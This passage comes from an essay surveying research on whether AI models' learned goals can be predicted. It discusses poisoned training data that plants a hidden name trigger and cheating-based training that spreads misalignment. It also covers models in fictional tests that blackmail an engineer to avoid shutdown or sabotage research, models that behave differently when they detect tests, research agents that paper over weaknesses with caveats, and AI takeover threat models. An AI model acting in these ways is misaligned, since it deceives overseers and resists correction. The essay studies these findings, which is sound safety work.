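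A third experiment used training examples of cheating on tasks, with instructions that openly asked the model to do whatever would pass the grading. Developers sometimes add such instructions so that the model will associate cheating with the request and behave well when the request is absent. Under those instructions, the model trained only on cheating gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7 per cent. Under ordinary instructions, the rate hardly changed.

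Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so either could be the reason for the hidden trait. Training on these lists alone mostly links the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't show in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the task without the trait, so training on both kinds links the trait to the name, which becomes a hidden trigger. Moving a few coins in CoinRun similarly separated the coin from the end of the level, but there the extra variety taught agents the intended goal.

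Their simplified model gives the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the name:

share = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is the similarity between the two kinds of task, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives 3 per cent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone, and 76 per cent after adding 100,000 clean ones with q = 1.

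Those figures are close to the measured 0 and 72 per cent, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration. For a dataset of 30,000 examples, the formula with q = 1 predicts the strongest effect when about half the data is poisoned, but in the experiment the effect was strongest at 30 per cent. A lower q would move the predicted peak to 30 per cent, so the formula can fit either result. It also can't explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean ones.

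The formula thus explains the results after the fact, and it covers traits and triggers in small models. It still rules out a simple approach to forecasting. Anyone who scored the 5,000 lists one by one, or trained a test model on them, would have judged them harmless.

### How training for good conduct generalises

Developers mainly want to know whether good behaviour taught in one setting will carry over to others. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three possible causes. Training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have had a gap, so that the model behaved as it had learned to in pre-training.

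The researchers concluded that the model misbehaved largely because its safety training differed from the tests. The training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. The model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was partly continuing a story about a fictional AI.

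Kutasov and colleagues then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of data and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime:

| Extra training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens in which an AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
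| About 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

The first of these datasets showed the right action every time and was very similar to the test, but it barely helped. The advice data looked quite different, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave an opinion, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data about temptations. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated test of misbehaviour.

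Training a model on scenarios close to those in a test can make the test a poor measure of how the model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

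Kutasov and colleagues predicted that training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, would improve its conduct in tests that the documents didn't mention. One reason was the earlier audit exercise, where training a model on some traits of a described character had brought out the rest. Together with stories about well-behaved AIs, the documents reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments, the benefits of the documents survived later reinforcement learning. The researchers were right about the direction of the effect but had no way to calculate its size beforehand. They write that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and that this limits their ability to predict results in new settings.

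The tests also reveal less about goals than the word "blackmail" suggests. In many of the scenarios, the instructions gave the model a strong goal, such as serving American interests, and avoiding shutdown was a means to it. These scenarios therefore tested which methods a model would use to pursue an assigned goal, not whether training had given it goals of its own. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered somewhat differently when researchers asked what "Claude" believes than when they asked what "you" believe, so it had not fully taken on the character that Anthropic described.

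Seven months later, Lindsey gave a less encouraging summary of Anthropic's experience. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since several of the many datasets Kutasov and colleagues tried worked badly. Lindsey also lists predicting how training will shape a model's alignment among the current needs that interpretability should serve, which implies that Anthropic can't yet predict this reliably.

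### Wrong goals or no stable goal

The search for a law of goals assumes that advanced models will have goals stable enough to predict. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested something close to this assumption by dividing a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

They ask a model the same question many times. Bias measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always says 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. One that says 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both are off by 3 every time, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as

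variance/(bias² + variance)

which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. They used a similar formula for the probabilities that models give to the options in multiple-choice tests.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because difficult questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although they were correct about as often as shorter ones.

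Larger models made fewer errors of both kinds, and whether the remainder became more coherent depended on the difficulty. If squared bias falls with size N as N^−a and variance as N^−b, then

variance/bias² ∝ N^(a−b)

so incoherence grows with size whenever a is larger than b. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. In another experiment, they trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a simple function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep to the path.

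Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Unlike most of the evidence on emergent misalignment, this is a forecast about future systems. It addresses whether errors will have a consistent direction, but not what that direction would be.

The researchers expect incoherence partly because systems that consistently optimise a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all the systems that could generate text or take actions. But the same is true of systems that write good English, and training produces those easily. A better reason is that small errors accumulate over a long series of actions unless something corrects them. When the researchers averaged several attempts at a question, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts and bias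 stayed the same. A system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again, though it may be able to notice and correct some mistakes.

The tests also covered only tasks with a known target, because bias can't be defined without one. The researchers believe that training had not substantially rewarded the wrong thing on these tasks. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people wanted. As models improve, the first part and the variance should shrink, and the researchers worry that the second part would then account for most of the error.

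The CoinRun agents' reward was correct, but when someone moved the coin, they kept running past it in the same direction, so most of their error would count as bias. Low incoherence on an earlier test would not have revealed this, because the error appeared only after the coin was moved. A model could also carry out its plans erratically and still keep returning to the same goal.

### Reaching beyond the original measurements

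The fourth test drawn from Kepler and Newton is whether a law predicts quantities that nobody used to fit it. Scaling laws fail this test for goals, because models with different goals can have the same loss. Some findings about character partly pass it.

Wang and colleagues ranked their features using nine models fine-tuned on obviously wrong answers. The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one, including models trained on insecure code or subtly wrong answers. They also trained a model to cheat on real programming problems. It showed no misalignment on the main test, but it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature was also more active in this model, so a measurement developed for one kind of misbehaviour gave some warning of another.

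The researchers found the feature by looking for behaviour they already knew about. When they ignored the test questions and ranked features only by their activity on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm-related features were still among the top hundred of 2.1 million. An auditor who did not know what was wrong could therefore have got a usable shortlist. But the ranking would not have shown which of the hundred caused harm, and the fine-tuning was brief and its effects were easy to see.

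The best example for goals is still CoinRun. If an agent's goal is to move right, it should run through permeable walls, which never appeared in training, and every agent that reached such a wall did so. A goal can therefore be a useful scientific quantity, because knowing it helps people predict behaviour in new situations. But the researchers inferred this goal by watching trained agents, and they left the question of which substitute goals agents are most likely to learn to future work.

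## Whether regularities without a full theory are enough for safety

Companies keep building stronger models although nobody can yet calculate which goals a model will learn. How reckless this is depends partly on how much theory safety requires. Engineers have made many dangerous machines tolerably safe with measurements, wide safety margins and only a partial theory of how the machines worked.

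### Engines, boilers and aircraft

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the analysis that thermodynamics grew from. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 relying on their own measurements. Simon and colleagues cite steam engines and aircraft as technologies that prompted theories, which then explained more than the machines themselves. Aerodynamics, for example, led to better aircraft and helped people understand how birds fly.

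Simon and colleagues use this history to show that a theory is worth seeking, but it is a less reassuring precedent for safety. In 1865, four decades after Carnot's analysis, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. Engineers eventually made boilers safer with better steel, regular inspection and a theory much narrower than thermodynamics.

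Imagine cutting a cylindrical boiler of radius r and length L in half lengthwise. Steam at pressure p pushes the halves apart with a force of 2rLp, and only the metal along the two cuts holds them together. If the wall has thickness t and carries a stress σ (force per unit of area), then

2tLσ = 2rLp, so σ = pr/t

An engineer can calculate the stress in a cylindrical boiler's wall without knowing what heat is, by multiplying the pressure by the radius and dividing by the wall's thickness. If the boiler has a radius of 0.75 metres, a wall 15 millimetres thick and a pressure of 1 megapascal, about ten times atmospheric pressure, the stress is 50 megapascals. Ordinary steel breaks at around 400 megapascals, so the boiler has an eightfold margin.

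The formula also justifies a safe test. Inspectors fill the boiler with cold water and pump it above its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so it stores little energy, and a weak boiler leaks or splits instead of exploding. The result also applies to steam because the stress depends on the pressure, not the fluid, though inspectors have to allow for steel being weaker when hot.

Deep learning has some partial theories of this sort, including µP and theories that help researchers trace which training examples influenced an output. But nobody has found a quantity for a model's goals that is comparable to stress in a boiler, with a known value beyond which the model becomes dangerous.

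Such a theory might have to predict only a few things. *The limited upside of interpretability* compares a large model acting in the world to an ecosystem, whose behaviour nobody can predict faster than it happens. Simple models of living things can still hold in new conditions if they predict very little. R. A. Fisher, for instance, explained why most species produce about as many males as females. When males are scarce, each has more offspring on average, so parents with more sons have more grandchildren, and the numbers even out. His explanation holds for both beetles and seals, but it predicts almost nothing else about either. The essay therefore favours simple safety plans, such as limiting the actions an AI can take, over plans that depend on reading its circuits.

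A commenter replied that circuits might supply the simple predictions. Nobody can predict the moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it searches and evaluates positions can predict that it will win. Researchers might similarly discover that a model checks whether it is still in a test, and that altering the result of this check greatly changes its behavior. The commenter admitted that this was unrealistically optimistic. Still, one such coarse prediction would be more useful for safety than a detailed account of most of the network.

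Another commenter defended interpretability against the complaint that it seldom beats simpler methods. By that standard, the commenter wrote, Darwin would have earned no credit until his ideas helped people breed better crops, and Einstein none until the atomic bomb. The commenter preferred to judge a young field by whether it makes principled predictions that could turn out to be false. Some of the work on circuits meets that standard. This is a good reason to fund the research, but a theory that takes decades to become useful can't protect people from models released in the next year.

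### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, a company that took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, fitted the carbon-fibre hull of its submersible with acoustic sensors and strain gauges. It accepted that the hull might fail but expected the sensors to give warning. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, told senior management that repeated dives could damage the hull, and that monitoring was not enough because a hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him.

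On 15 July 2022, passengers on the submersible *Titan* heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate, its operator, recognised this as an emergency, according to Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Titan* made a few more deep dives without trouble, but on 18 June 2023 it imploded, killing everyone aboard.

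Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies, like OceanGate, have readings they can't interpret. In laboratory experiments, researchers can sometimes induce models to try to kill their operators. Nobody can tell whether such a model is planning strategically or acting the way it thinks an AI is supposed to act. Yudkowsky and Soares expect engineers to choose the harmless explanation. They accept that the engineers might be right most of the time, but think that isn't enough when a single failure is lethal.

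The story is a better example of ignored knowledge than of missing theory. Lochridge described the danger more than four years before the bang, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that experts guessed the technical problems in advance. OceanGate could also have stopped diving after any permanent change that nobody could explain, a rule that requires hardly any theory. AI developers would find the same rule much harder to follow. Language models do unexplained things all the time, and a company that stopped for each one would never release anything. Developers need at least a partial theory to decide which surprises should make them stop.

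Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is worse off than submarine engineering in another way. Engineers learned from the many early submarines that flooded, crashed or exploded, but the two think nobody would survive a failure with superintelligence to learn from it. Even if the world somehow went back to the week before a superintelligence killed everyone, they write, experts still would not know what the AI had been thinking. They believe people might learn to read the signs after a few dozen such resets.

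### Whether evidence from weaker systems carries over

Optimists expect to learn from weaker systems, whose failures people survive, and to apply the lessons to the next generation. The two sides disagree about whether this evidence applies to much stronger systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on methods developed on weaker systems to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed tests on Earth.

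Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that they never make clear why there should be such a clean break. Kraus suspects they assume machine intelligence will leap ahead at some threshold, as human intelligence did when our brains grew several times larger than chimpanzees'. Nobody knows whether it will, and without a leap, improving safety one generation at a time could keep working.

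Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability, however. Even if ability rises smoothly, some model will be the first that could seize power and keep it. That model would be in the position of Soares's candidate for dictator once he has an army. Smooth progress would still help if earlier models that could almost seize power tried and failed, because people could learn a lot from those attempts. But models that judge their chances well might decide to wait.

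The book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which can prove the Riemann hypothesis when it finishes training and goes on to take over the world. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*), and no takeover has followed. This is a little evidence that mathematical ability at that level doesn't have to come with either the ability or the inclination to seize power, but we can infer little from it about models that are also far better at everything else.

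In deep learning, how far a regularity can be trusted without a full theory has so far depended on what it predicts. Forecasts of loss have held across much larger jumps in compute than forecasts of reinforcement-learning scores, and Anthropic's safety training carried over poorly from conversations to work with software tools. Success at predicting loss is therefore little reason to trust a prediction about a model's goals.

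The commenter who mentioned Darwin and Einstein suggested that researchers might look for theories whose assumptions survive any small change to the system, as those of some of the most successful theories in physics do. By contrast, a little training can break a theory's assumption that some quantity is exactly zero. A new design or a large increase in complexity could still break the more robust assumptions, but people would notice. If some property of networks that matters for safety is robust in this sense, developers could carry evidence about it from one generation to the next and would see when to stop doing so. Nobody has yet found such a property for networks' goals.

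Running more tests is a poor substitute for a full theory. A model that fails at a rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all of n independent tests, which is about 5 per cent when p = 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails fewer than 3 times in 10,000. That may be good enough for a chatbot that recommends restaurants, but at that rate a model that takes a billion actions could fail almost 300,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet, which is false if the model can detect tests and behaves differently in them.

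### A decade or a year

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues listed ten open problems that they expect a theory of training to solve in the next decade. These include predicting the exponents of scaling laws, defining a feature mathematically and explaining why some training algorithms work better than others. None of the ten is about which goals a model will learn. The closest is whether training favours simple functions, and in what sense those functions are simple. An answer might help predict which of two rules a network learns when both fit its data.

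The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects powerful AI much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

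Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. From this, they calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent. But METR would not be surprised if the overall figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and the estimate covers only one company. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several simpler trends and got dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

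The AI 2027 group has been wrong in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. By November, the acceleration due to AI seemed to be five months ahead of the scenario. Some other people have also shortened their forecasts, though many remain sceptical. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

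Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will determine how quickly it changes society. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They want a wide range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Having several defences makes safety less dependent on a theory of goals. Their argument is less reassuring about AI that companies use inside their own laboratories, where its use doesn't depend on hospitals or regulators adapting.

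The two groups disagree more directly about research. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use per paper, plus processors for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results.

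The agents did all the engineering without human help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents tested their ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers pointed out weaknesses, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. This evidence is limited because there were only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and stronger models have appeared since. But developing a theory of deep learning would require much of the judgement that the agents lacked, such as knowing when to abandon an approach.

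### Whether AI could supply the theory

AI might shorten the decade that Simon and colleagues expect. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of the results are full solutions and another 27 per cent settle special cases. Only about a fifth are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs. Each result took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use.

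Some gaps in the theory of deep learning are problems of this kind. Someone could ask a model to derive the data exponent that Barkeshli and colleagues measured for random walks, or to calculate the learning coefficient of a network for which mathematicians have only upper bounds. AI has already helped explain a known regularity in physics. Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had found a puzzling mathematical relationship in the physics of jamming, the process by which loose grains lock into a rigid mass. A decade later they explained it with Claude's help, as Skuse (2026) describes in *Nobel Prize-winning physicist and team use Claude AI to solve decades-old math*. But Parisi and Zamponi already knew what they wanted to explain, whereas researchers studying a model's goals still have to decide what to measure.

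Ten years of theoretical work would take almost six years at 1.7 times the normal pace, and finishing it within a year would require a tenfold acceleration. If AI speeds up theory and the development of stronger models by the same factor, the theory will be just as late relative to the models. AI therefore has to speed up theory more than model development. That could happen because proofs are easy to check, but so are many of the tasks involved in building better models.

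A correct proof is also less useful when nobody understands it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. He sees this as another reason to keep human understanding central to research, unless people are happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well. For safety, leaving that work to AI would mean trusting the systems that the theory was supposed to help people judge.

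Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan of having AI solve alignment. They think an AI able to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good proposals from bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out that AI in the near future will be capable enough to offer useful insights and aligned enough not to kill anyone. The results in mathematics support Kraus on capability, since models have produced important ideas there. Nobody had to trust the models' motives, because people or computers could check the proofs.

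Computer checking can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe a real network or that a formal definition of "goal" captures what people are worried about. Scientists can test a proposed formula for scaling exponents by training models and measuring the loss, but to test a theory of goals they would need models whose goals they already knew, such as those with planted objectives. A theory that worked on those models might still fail for goals that nobody had intended.
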